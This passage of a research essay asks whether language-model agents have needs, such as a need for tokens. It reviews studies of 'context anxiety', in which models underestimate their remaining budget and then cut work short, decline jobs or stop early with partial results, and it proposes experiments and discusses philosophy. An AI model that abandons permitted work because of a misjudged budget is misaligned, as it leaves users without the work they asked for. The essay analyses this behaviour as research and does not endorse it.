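To test what survives a reset, the experimenter asks each copy to write notes for its next session and then clears the context. In the new session, K is either full or still at its old level, the display is either visible or hidden, and the agent either receives its notes or doesn't. With no display and no notes, the two copies should behave the same, and any difference would suggest a leak, such as a file left over from the earlier session. With the display but no notes, an agent with a need should again give up documents when K is low, while an agent that merely tracks K would carry on editing.

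The notes are harder to interpret because they can contain instructions as well as facts. If the agent writes that K is at 10, it learns about the deficit in the next session much as it would from the display. If it writes that getting more K matters above everything else, it may follow that as an instruction in the next session. The experimenter can check for this by cutting the notes down to the number alone, and can also make the notes disagree with the display. Suppose an agent calls the function often when both indicate a shortage. If it stops when the notes indicate a shortage but the display shows that K is full, its state follows the current deficit. If it keeps calling the function, it is acting on the notes.

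## Does an agent that is running out of tokens need them?

The supply K in the last section's experiment was invented, but the tokens left in a language-model agent's context window are a real supply that shrinks as the agent works. In September 2025, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried and left work unfinished when it estimated that it was nearly out of tokens. Cognition called this "context anxiety". A model with no need for tokens would also hurry if it underestimated how many it had left, so the behaviour alone doesn't establish the hunger-like need that the name suggests.

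### The budget and the countdown

Everything in a session takes up room in the context window, including the user's messages, the files and search results that tools return, and the model's replies. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* gives the standard size for Sonnet 4.5 as 200,000 tokens, with larger windows for some customers. A request that no longer fits produces an error, so an agent that fills its window halfway through a job can't simply continue. The harness, the program that runs the model in a loop, usually acts before the window fills. It may replace the older part of the conversation with a summary, which engineers call compaction, or start a new session with notes from the old one.

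Sonnet 4.5 receives its token total at the start of a session and an update after each tool call, such as 35,000 tokens used and 165,000 left. Anthropic trained the model to use these numbers to keep working until the very end. Developers can also give some newer Claude models a task budget, which is a suggested number of tokens for a whole job. Anthropic's *Task budgets* explains that the model sees a running countdown of this budget and should use it to finish in an orderly way, but nothing forces it to stop at zero.

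Unlike the robot's battery in the sorting room, the token budget matters to nearly everything the agent does. Let r be the number of tokens it has left and s the number that the rest of the job will take. An agent that only tracks its budget should start to wrap up when its estimates satisfy

ŝ > r̂,

because a short report that is complete is usually worth more than a long one that breaks off. An agent that has 20,000 tokens and expects to need 50,000 is planning well if it cuts the job down. Anthropic warns developers about this case. If Claude gets a task budget of 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, it may decline the job, do a much smaller version of it or stop early with a partial result.

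The agent wraps up too soon if it underestimates r or overestimates s, and it keeps working on a job it can't finish if it underestimates s. A need for tokens would be visible only when the agent correctly believes that r is well above s and still saves tokens or tries to get more.

### A model that misjudged its room

According to Fortune (2025), Cognition saw Sonnet 4.5 take shortcuts or leave tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of tokens left. The model consistently underestimated how many remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise. A model that receives exact counts shouldn't have to estimate, so perhaps the counts didn't reach it in Devin, or they had too little effect on its estimates.

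Cognition fixed this by enabling the model's million-token window but capping its use at 200,000 tokens. The model then worked normally again. It had no more usable room than before, so its behaviour presumably changed because its estimate of r did. This evidence comes from engineers rebuilding a product, not from a controlled experiment, but it closely matches what we would expect from a planner that had been misjudging r.

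Later models do this less. In a March 2026 post about long coding jobs, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 had largely lost the tendency. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the behaviour as gone when Opus 4.5 ran in the harness built for Sonnet 4.5. But it came back in a milder form. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, this 2026 model occasionally trims its work or suggests a new session during very long sessions, most often when the harness shows it a countdown. Anthropic advises developers to hide the countdown if they can, and otherwise to tell the model that it has ample room.

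### Worrying about the length of an answer

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, July 2026) is the first systematic study of context anxiety. The researchers gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 4,095 for twelve. The models had to write out every move, so the researchers knew roughly how long a correct answer would be.

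A language model read each reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its answer, to detect worry. It looked for remarks that the full answer would be too long to write out, and ignored remarks that the puzzle was hard. It agreed only moderately with human annotators on 50 traces, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.48.

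Igbinedion and colleagues then fitted

Y = α + βC + μ_model + γ_disks + ε,

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and C measures the worry. The terms μ and γ adjust for the model and the number of disks. The estimate of β was −0.153, so accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower when a model worried. A similar regression on correct answers found that the worried ones used about 2,300 more tokens, or 54% more.

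The paper describes these as effects of context anxiety, but its design doesn't support that causal claim. A model that says the answer is too long and stops has already failed, so the worry it expresses is sometimes just a description of the failure. The extra length could also have caused the worry, since a model that has been writing for a long time has more reason and more opportunity to comment on length.

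The adjustment for difficulty is also too simple, because it assumes that extra disks lower every model's accuracy equally. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini both solved every two-disk puzzle, but with eight disks DeepSeek-R1 solved 29% and o4-mini 61%. DeepSeek-R1 was also among the models that worried most when they failed. The regression could therefore count some of DeepSeek-R1's greater difficulty with large puzzles as an effect of worry.

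Some of the worry was probably justified. The researchers estimate that Claude models need about 25 tokens per move, or about 102,000 for twelve disks, but they capped Claude's output at 64,000. Sonnet 4.5 has a recorded accuracy of 2% on these puzzles, so the estimate may be too high. The other models needed about 53,000 tokens. Two of them had a limit of 60,000, which left under 7,000 for any reasoning that counted toward the limit.

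The researchers attribute the worry to models overestimating s. Models that worried overestimated their token use by 24%, while the others underestimated theirs by 19%. But the researchers asked for these estimates after the model had finished, by showing it the solution and asking how many tokens it contained. If a model gave up after 100 tokens and then guessed 124, that would count as a 24% overestimate, but it wouldn't show what the model had expected before it gave up.

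On a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, answers that expressed worry about length were again less accurate, but the correct ones were shorter rather than longer. The prompt asked only for a list of moves, and the largest grids needed about 24 moves, so the worry was plainly mistaken.

The researchers came closest to an intervention when they further trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on reasoning from correct solutions that contained no sign of worry. They trained it on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on odd numbers. With five disks, the rate of detected worry fell from 28% to 12% and accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. Training on all the correct solutions, worried or not, lowered accuracy to 46.7%. The choice of examples therefore mattered, but the examples without worry may also have contained better methods. On small grids, accuracy rose from 3.3%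 to 30% after training on the examples without worry, and most of that gain also appeared after training on all the correct solutions (23.3%).

Igbinedion and colleagues may not have measured quite the same thing that Cognition saw. Only 10.7% of Sonnet 4.5's failures involved worry about length, compared with 73.4% for the older Sonnet 3.7, which has no built-in countdown. Because each model's output limit stayed the same throughout, the study can't show whether a larger budget would have reduced the worry.

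### Clearing space early

In November 2026, Devoto, Vem and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA let four models get tokens back by replacing any part of their history with a summary (*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*). An indicator showed how full the context was. The models answered questions about US government finances from a large set of documents and took part in machine learning competitions, with budgets from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens.

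In the standard instructions, the researchers told the model to consider compacting only when it had used 85% of its budget. They also tested each model without that sentence to see when it would compact. The table shows the median share of the budget in use at the first compaction.

| Model | Budget (tokens) | Told to wait until 85% | Not told to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 128,000 | About 84% | 29% |
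| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 256,000 | 83% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 128,000 | Almost never compacted | 16% |

GPT-6.1 Sol was less sensitive to the instruction. Opus 5.5 first cleared space on its own when about 20,000 tokens were in use and more than 100,000 were free.

Devoto and colleagues call this context anxiety too, but early compaction can be useful, since models find it harder to pick out relevant information in a long history. With tight budgets, letting models control compaction sometimes helped a lot. At 32,000 tokens, GPT scored 56% on the finance questions when it managed its own context, compared with 21% when the harness compacted automatically. With 128,000 tokens or more, early compaction seems to hurt some models. Without the instruction to wait, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower than they did with automatic compaction. GPT and Opus showed no comparable change.

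Training may explain the early compaction. Kimi's developers penalised overly long runs during reinforcement learning, and Devoto and colleagues suggest that this taught the model to save tokens even when it has space to spare. If so, the early compaction is a habit, like the delivery robot's learned detours.

### Agents that ignore their budgets

Other agents err in the opposite direction. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) limited how many web searches an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro could make to answer hard-to-research questions. The agent averaged 13.77 searches with a budget of 30 and 14.24 with a budget of 100. It stopped when it thought it had an adequate answer or was stuck, unaware that it had searches left.

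These budgets limit tool calls, not tokens, and in most runs neither limit had any effect. Liu and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the questions required more than 50 tool calls. But accuracy was only 12.6% with the larger budget, so the agent had good reason to keep searching. When they displayed the remaining budget after every tool call, accuracy rose to 14.6%. The display also included an instruction to make the best use of resources, so the improvement may not come from the number alone. Without the display, the agent had no readout of its remaining budget, so its indifference to the budget is not evidence that it lacks a need.

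Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether agents can estimate s. They recorded five models on tasks such as pushing boxes around a grid and fixing software, without a budget limit. They then replayed each run up to every turn and asked the same model either to give a range for the resources it would still use or to say that it could no longer finish.

In all four kinds of task, all five models underestimated their remaining usage more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated success as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. On the software tasks, even the best model's estimated ranges contained the true usage only 44% of the time. Special training on the box puzzle raised a small model's rate there to at most 47%.

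If language models were generally pessimistic about their resources, as "context anxiety" suggests, these estimates should have erred the other way. Both findings can still be right, because Sonnet 4.5 seems to have misjudged r, while Lin and colleagues asked about s, and the models in their study weren't at risk of running out while they worked. Together, the findings show that a model can badly misjudge either side of the inequality. An observer therefore can't infer a need from when an agent chooses to stop without knowing what the agent believes about its budget.

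### The verdict on each test

No study so far gives good evidence that a language-model agent needs tokens. The results mostly suggest that tokens are a tracked quantity, which the agent often tracks poorly.

*Unrelated contexts.* Hardly anyone has tested whether a low token budget affects an agent when the budget is irrelevant to its task. The reported behaviours of wrapping up, taking shortcuts and clearing space all save tokens for a job that the agent believes might run out of them. Sofroniew and colleagues saw the "desperate" reading rise when tokens ran low, but running low was a problem for the task at hand. A sample prompt in Anthropic's advice to developers comes closest to making the budget irrelevant, by telling Claude that the harness will compact its context automatically so it can work indefinitely. If Claude then stops wrapping up early, it was probably concerned about finishing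 the job. However, the prompt also orders Claude never to stop early, and even a model that needs tokens might obey that order.

*Satiation.* Cognition's remedy stopped the shortcuts, but it changed the model's reading of its remaining tokens instead of the supply, and a planner would respond to a better reading too. Compaction does free space. In Anthropic's experience with Sonnet 4.5, however, context anxiety could continue after compaction, and only a completely new session reliably ended it. A need that follows the present deficit should have subsided once the space was freed, and so should the caution of a planner that knew about the space. Perhaps the model still underestimated its remaining space, or the summary kept earlier remarks about running out. A new session removes those remarks as well as freeing space, so its success doesn't show which change mattered.

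*Competition.* Sonnet 4.5 gave up some of its work, and Kimi and DeepSeek gave up some accuracy. These losses were real, and the leftover tokens had no use once the job was over. But a mistaken belief explains Sonnet's loss, and a trained habit of keeping the context short explains the others. The timing also fits poorly with a need. If a deficit of 16% were enough to make Opus act, a deficit of 80% should have been hard to resist, yet one sentence made it almost never compact. Kimi and DeepSeek waited almost exactly as long as they were instructed to. This doesn't rule out a need, since a hungry person can still wait for dinner, but nothing in the results shows that the models found it hard to wait.

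With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Opus also usually gave its answer and ended the task at the first warning that space was low, although it could have cleared space and continued. The other models mostly cleared space. Finishing early makes sense for an agent that wants to deliver something before it runs out, but it is unusual for an agent short of a resource because it doesn't restore the supply.

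*Persistence.* Starting a new session ended Sonnet 4.5's context anxiety, but it also emptied the context window. With no shortage to detect, an agent that needed tokens would have behaved the same as one that didn't. The tendency to worry does persist across sessions, but as a disposition in the weights, which is why it could differ between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A fair test requires a shortage that outlasts the session, as a low battery does. The context window doesn't normally provide one, but a task budget can, because a developer can carry the remaining amount into a request that contains none of the earlier conversation.

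### The experiment that nobody has run

Task budgets would make the missing experiment fairly easy. The developer can set the number at which the countdown resumes, so a researcher could raise or lower it midway through a job. Anthropic has described an accidental version of this, in which a developer's software subtracts the same tokens twice, so the countdown falls too fast and Claude wraps up earlier than it has to. Nobody seems to have then restored the correct number to see whether Claude goes back to full-length work.

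Raising the token countdown midway would show whether the agent stops hurrying once it has enough tokens, but an agent that only tracks its budget should stop too. The researcher therefore also needs a test in which the budget shouldn't affect the choice. Suppose an agent has one document left to edit, after which the session ends and any unused tokens disappear. It can choose a document worth 10 points that takes 3,000 tokens or one worth 6 points that takes 1,000. The countdown shows 15,000 tokens in half the runs and 80,000 in the other half. Either document fits easily within both budgets, so an agent that only tracks its budget should always choose the 10-point document. If it chooses the 6-point document more often at 15,000, something besides good planning is affecting its choice.

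The researcher should first rule out a mistaken estimate. Models are poor at predicting their own token use, so the researcher should state how many tokens each document takes and ask the agent, before it chooses, whether both would fit. A second countdown, for something the job doesn't use, such as storage space, would serve as a control, as humidity did in the sorting room.

Habit is harder to exclude, because developers may have trained the model to write less when a token countdown is low. The researcher could add a function like the one for K, which adds 20,000 tokens to the countdown and deducts 2 points from the agent's score. On the last document the extra tokens are useless, and a habit of writing less gives the agent no reason to give up points for them. If the agent does so anyway, gives up more points when the countdown is lower, and stops after someone else adds tokens to the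 budget, a need for tokens would be a reasonable explanation.

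## Which tests could current agent architectures pass, even in principle?

The token experiment is worth running only if a language model could pass it. An agent has a need only if it has a level that tracks the deficit and its policy gives that level some weight. The weight depends mostly on training, while the architecture determines where the level can be stored and how long it can last.

### Where an agent can keep the level

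The simplest policy has no memory and chooses each action from its current input alone. Metoyer's agents had this kind of policy. The environment program kept their three need levels and passed them to a small network at every step, along with what each agent could see. A robot with such a policy could act on a low battery in any setting where its gauge was visible. If someone covered the gauge, the robot would choose with the same probabilities whether its battery was full or nearly empty.

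A recurrent policy can carry the charge level from step to step in its hidden state, so a robot with such a policy could keep pressing the charging button after someone covers the gauge. A reset normally clears the hidden state, and the robot then has to read the gauge again.

A language model with fixed weights relies on the text in its context window. In Masumori and Ikegami's survival simulation, the program stored the agent's energy level and wrote the current value into the prompt, for instance 343 units, and the model only read it. In a new session, the model has no record of the level unless a program supplies it again.

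Memory files are one way to do this. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, from September 2025, describes a tool that lets Claude create, read, edit and delete files on the developer's storage, where they remain between conversations. A note that K is at 10 would survive a reset, though it could go out of date. The model could also edit the number without changing the supply, like a robot with a switch that makes its gauge read full.

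A harness can instead keep the level in ordinary code. *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design* (2025) does this for hunger and fatigue with a rule of the form

Nₜ = min(N_max, Nₜ₋₁ + increase − relief).

The need grows with time up to a maximum and falls when an action satisfies it. *CitySim* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) used similar code to simulate 1,000 residents of Tokyo with a language model. Each resident has scores from 0 to 1 for hunger, energy, safety and social connection, and a low score means a strong need. Suppose the hunger score starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.1 an hour. After five hours it reaches its threshold of 0.3, so hunger can interrupt the resident's plans, and the harness adds it to the description of the character the model plays.

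Finally, a model's weights could change while it is in use. Two copies with different histories could then behave differently after a reset, even without notes or a display. But to indicate a need, the change has to reverse when the deficit ends. If low charge strengthens the tendency to press the button and a full battery doesn't weaken it again, the robot has learned a habit.

In the table, "yes" means that the architecture allows an agent to pass, not that existing agents do.

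| Architecture | Unrelated contexts | Satiation | Competition | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without memory | Yes, while its input shows the level | Yes, as soon as its input shows the refill | Yes, because it can weigh the displayed level against the task | Only if the deficit outlasts the reset and the input shows it |
| Recurrent policy | Yes, even for a while after the gauge disappears | Yes, if new readings replace the stored level | Yes, and it can take account of earlier sacrifices | Within an episode from its hidden state; after a reset, only from a new reading |
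| Language model with a context window | Yes, if the text gives the level | Yes, though old messages about the shortage may interfere | Yes, though it may be following an implied instruction | Within a session from the text; afterwards, only if a program shows the level again |
| The same model with memory files | Yes, once it has read the file | Only if something updates the file or the model checks the supply | Yes, though its notes may act as instructions | Yes, but the recorded level may be out of date |
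| Harness with a need variable | Yes, because code can bring up the need during any task | Yes, if the code lowers the need after relief | Yes, because code can interrupt the task | Yes, if the harness saves the variable between sessions |
| Model whose weights change in use | Yes, if the change affects more than one learned action | Only if the weights change back | Yes, though the updates may teach a fixed habit | Yes, because a reset leaves the new weights in place |

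Even a policy without memory can give weight to a number in its input, so no architecture rules out passing the first three tests. If a language model shows no need for tokens, that is therefore more likely because of its training than its architecture. Persistence depends more on the architecture, but an agent without memory can still show it if the deficit lasts and the agent can read the gauge.

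### Agents with built-in needs

Designers have built needs into some agents, so a good set of tests should detect them. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, August 2026) describes a simulated forager with hunger, thirst and suffocation. It moves around a grid of 36 squares, two with food and two with water. Its food and water levels start at 5 and fall by 1 per step, and it dies if either reaches zero. Its air level falls while it stands on water and recovers elsewhere. Running out of air doesn't kill the forager but makes staying on the water less attractive, so suffocation competes with thirst. A fourth channel never changes and serves as a control.

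The forager can't sense all four channels accurately at once. If κ is the probability that a channel's reading is correct, the four values of κ can add up to at most 2.6. One version of the forager sets each of them to 0.65. A second version estimates each need as

need = (5 − s)/5,

where s is the level it believes it has, and raises κ to 0.90 for the greatest need, leaving about 0.57 for each of the others. A third version does the same for the smallest need. The researchers ran 100 trials of up to 60 steps for each of 32 random seeds on 11 layouts.

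The version that attended to its greatest need survived 41.4% of trials, compared with 19.9% for the version that spread its accuracy evenly. The version that attended to its smallest need did worse than both. Even a planner with a perfect model of the environment survived only about 66% of the time. In a separate analysis of three easier layouts, the most successful version gave 49% of its attention to thirst, 33% to hunger, 17% to suffocation and 2% to the control. The program always assigns the control channel a need of zero, so the 2% figure is not evidence that the forager had learned to ignore it.

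The survival rates don't measure how strong the needs are either. All three versions have the same preference for full levels and differ only in how they divide their accuracy, which lets the most successful one track its needs better. This division affects its plans as well as its beliefs. When the researchers made the planner treat all channels as equally accurate, about half the benefit disappeared.

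The forager passes the satiation test by construction, since a full level sets the need to zero and its attention moves elsewhere. Its needs compete with one another, but it has no other objective to give up for them. Keeping its levels high is its whole task, so there is no context in which hunger is irrelevant. It also fails the persistence test because the researchers refill its body before every trial, so its hunger doesn't carry over, although what it has learned about its sensors does.

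The test would be fairer if the researchers gave the forager coins to collect in a trial of only three steps, starting with food at 4 and plenty of water. The forager would finish with at least 1 unit of food, so it could not starve. If it tracked food only to survive, it would collect coins. But its planner prefers full levels at every step, so it should give up some coins for food unless the coins are worth too much.

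Building a need into the reward doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will act on it sensibly. In Metoyer's main task, picking up the key satisfied one of the agent's three needs, even if the agent had only just dropped it. When needs grew by 1/20 per step, at least 9 of 10 agents without the reset action kept picking up the key. This held that need at about 0.1 to 0.3 on average, while the other two stayed at 0.9 or higher, near their maximum of 1. This behaviour earned less than the best route to the goal on all 200 layouts.

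*Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) describes an agent with a built-in signal that grows with deficits such as low energy and discourages wasteful actions. The agent then uses its resources more slowly, which weakens the signal. A weaker signal would show satiation only if the deficit had shrunk.

Another 2026 study, *Testing Behavioral Theories of Motivation in Atari Agents*, adds mechanisms from several theories of motivation to an agent that learns by trial and error. It aims to compare their effects on exploration and on responses to cues, but it does not yet have full results. The comparison could be useful because the theories make different predictions about satiation. A simple drive theory predicts that food cues lose their effect once the agent has eaten, whereas on Berridge's account they can still prompt eating.

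### Is a need just another term in the reward?

A sceptic could say that all these agents are ordinary reward maximisers. Let x be the robot's external situation and c its charge. Yoshida and colleagues treat an agent's state as a combination of the two, (x, c). The designer can then reward the robot with

R = value of parcels sorted + w × [D(c) − D(c′)],

where D is the drive, c′ is the charge after the action and w is the weight on charge.

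If w is positive, the robot can earn reward in the sorting room by pressing the charging button, even though the charge doesn't help with sorting. It stops pressing when the battery is full and starts again the next morning if the battery is low. With the values from the section on competition and w = 1, it gives up as many as eight parcels to press the button once at 20% charge. A standard learning algorithm could find this policy without treating charge differently from parcels.

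Yoshida and colleagues also show that maximising the reduction in drive is equivalent to keeping the drive low over time. Let Dₜ be the drive at step t, and let γ be the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. Over T steps, the total reward from drive reduction is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2)D_{T−1}) − γ^(T−1)D_T.

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the agent earns more by keeping later drives low. Suppose the drive starts at 9 and the agent can eliminate it on the first step or the third. With γ at 0.9, acting on the first step earns 9 and acting on the third earns 0.81 × 9 = 7.29. With γ at 1, both earn 9 because only the final drive matters, so the proof requires γ to be below 1. If γ is only slightly below 1, a built-in need may create little urgency. At γ = 0.99, delaying relief by one step reduces the total reward by only 1%.

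The sceptic can also use the definition of a need state against these agents. If a robot's assigned objective includes charge, a low battery is always relevant to that objective, so the robot would only be tracking a quantity, even though it behaves exactly as if it had a need.

But the definition refers to the objective in the situation under test, which can differ from the training reward. The designer could train the robot on R, fix its weights and then assign it only to sort parcels. If it still gives up parcels for charge, its battery level affects what it pursues even though it is irrelevant to the job. The experimenter would still have to rule out habit.

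Reward maximisation can produce a need, as the sceptic says. The remaining difference is that an agent gives the level of a need terminal weight, meaning that it values the level for its own sake, but uses a tracked quantity only as information about how to get something else. Suppose a parcel-sorting robot could have either 20% or 80% charge just before a technician replaces its battery, with the same number of parcels sorted either way. A robot that uses charge only as information should be indifferent between the two outcomes, while one that gives charge terminal weight should prefer 80%.

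Behaviour in training may not show which kind of robot it is. If charge always helped with deliveries, robots that valued charge, deliveries or the reward signal could all have done equally well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues more generally that very different motivations can produce behaviour that earns high reward in reinforcement learning. A robot could therefore acquire a need for charge even if its designer set w to zero, or fail to acquire one even if w was positive.

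Some defenders of artificial needs argue that a single reward cannot represent them properly. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, point out that being 8/10 overheated and 8/10 suffocated is not the same as having 16/20 of a total need, because relieving one doesn't make up for the other. But they accept that an agent must use a single criterion to choose between actions. Their agent computes this criterion using a model that keeps the needs separate. A reward maximiser can do the same if its state lists the level of each needed quantity and its reward includes a severe penalty for letting any of them run out.

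Solms and colleagues also discuss an agent that seeks a place where it no longer gets what it needs. Zebrafish can learn to prefer a place where they received a drug, although the drug meets no nutritional need. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would likewise return to signals that used to precede relief. They expect critics to say that this only hijacks a reward signal, and they reply that the same may be true of human addiction. They think the mechanism matters more than the behaviour. The agent cannot observe its body directly, so it has to infer its needs and can be wrong about them.

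They are mainly interested in whether such an agent feels anything. The agent's return to a broken charger has a simpler explanation than a need for charge. A robot that values charge only as a means of making deliveries would also return if it believed the charger still worked.

### Whose need is it?

Suppose a language-model agent gives up finished documents because a file records that K is low. The file holds the level, the model reads it, and the assistant persona talks about the shortage. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) treats the boundary between an agent and its environment as a design choice and judges it by how well the system works. But that choice also affects whether the agent meets the definition of a need state. If the file is part of the agent, the agent has a lasting internal level; otherwise, the file is more like a gauge that the agent reads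 in each session.

Philosophers have debated a similar question about who users are talking to when they talk to a language model. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the candidates that David Chalmers considers: the model, the hardware running it, a virtual instance of it, or a thread that links the instances handling one conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, and attributes "quasi-desires" to it. Congdon thinks the search for the interlocutor's physical location is a dead end.

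Jonathan Birch denies that any lasting character is present. A data centre in Vancouver might process one reply and one in Virginia the next, with only the transcript connecting them. Birch compares this to seeing a different doctor at each appointment, where having the full transcript doesn't make the new doctor the same person as the old one. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, reply that two running copies of a model, unlike two doctors, can be functionally identical. They also place the character's mind in the interaction between user and model, not inside either one. On their view, a character could continue through a conversation even if different models produced its replies.

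Whether an agent can have a need doesn't depend on this debate, because a need doesn't require a continuous character. If K stays low and each new instance reads it and acts to restore it, the larger system could have a need even if Birch is right. A more useful question is which parts of the system store K's level and which parts give it weight in decisions.

An experimenter could find out by changing one part at a time:

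- Replace the model but keep the file and harness. If the agent gives up just as many documents for K, the weight probably comes from the file or harness. If it stops, the old model was probably contributing it.
- Change the persona but keep the model, file and harness. If the sacrifices stop, the need depends on the character that the model is playing.
- Keep the model and persona but remove the file. If the agent can still read K and the sacrifices continue, the file was not necessary.

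In Bougie and Watanabe's simulation, much of the need for food is in the harness, whose code lowers the hunger score and decides when hunger takes priority. The harness asks the language model to judge how much a meal or other event should change the score. The hungry resident is a persona, and its hunger doesn't reflect a real shortage of food. This simulated need can still direct the resident's behaviour, but it isn't evidence that the model itself lacks anything.

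The Automaton, an open-source agent that pays for its own computing, can face a real shortage of money. According to Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, its program monitors a digital wallet, saves resources when the balance is low and stops when it reaches zero. The shortage belongs to the whole system rather than to its language model, which can still run for other customers. But Bankless describes survival as the Automaton's design goal, so money serves its assigned objective. To test for a need, an experimenter would have to give it a job that extra money would not help it do.

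### Does a need require something to lose?

Some researchers think an agent must be able to run out of something it depends on. *AGI Needs Hunger* (2026) argues that current AI systems lack motivation because they pursue objectives set from outside and have no internal pressure to keep themselves going. Animals must spend energy to stay alive, and their thinking developed under that constraint. The paper proposes an "artificial hunger" based on scarce energy, and claims that general AI will need something like it for real agency, self-directed learning and consciousness.

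Solms and colleagues similarly contrast their forager, which dies if it misjudges its needs for too long, with language models, whose survival isn't threatened by a wrong answer. Their forager is simulated, so the researchers do not require a biological body. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) goes further, arguing that an organism's struggle to maintain itself is inseparable from its physical make-up, while a data centre's energy use belongs to the equipment that supports the model. On that view, connecting a language model to a battery would not be enough.

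Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, reply that survival is just a difficult, long-term goal. They think an agent is motivated only if it ranks some states above others and this ranking connects to something outside its symbols. Their example is a language-model agent that sells code and data processing online to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. They assume its computing costs almost nothing, so it can pursue money without needing any to keep running. Suri, in *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation*, also argues that machines can be motivated without conscious experience, but thinks they should learn from how motivation works in living minds.

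In the sense used here, a deficit counts as a need if it changes behaviour in the right way, even if it doesn't threaten the agent's existence. Scarcity alone is not sufficient, because a delivery robot can run out of charge while treating its battery level only as information. Scarcity doesn't seem necessary either, since Metoyer's agents had needs for new views and opened doors but did not die when those needs went unmet.

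Scarcity may still explain why needs arise. Animals that ignored hunger left fewer descendants, and developers have a reason to train a program to seek money if it stops when its money runs out. In *Metabolic Self-Organization*, Li tries to create such pressure in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by making each token use up part of a limited energy budget. Li hypothesizes that the risk of running out will encourage agency.

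To test whether real scarcity matters, researchers could train two copies of a model with the same countdown and rewards. At zero, one copy's run would end permanently, while the program would save the other's state and resume it later without showing the model that anything had happened. They would then test both copies in the sorting room or on documents that need no extra energy. If the copies behaved the same, the information and rewards would be enough to produce their behaviour. *AGI Needs Hunger* promises testable predictions, so this result should count against its claim about agency. It would not refute the view that only a living body can have needs of its own, since that view doesn't depend on what the agent does.
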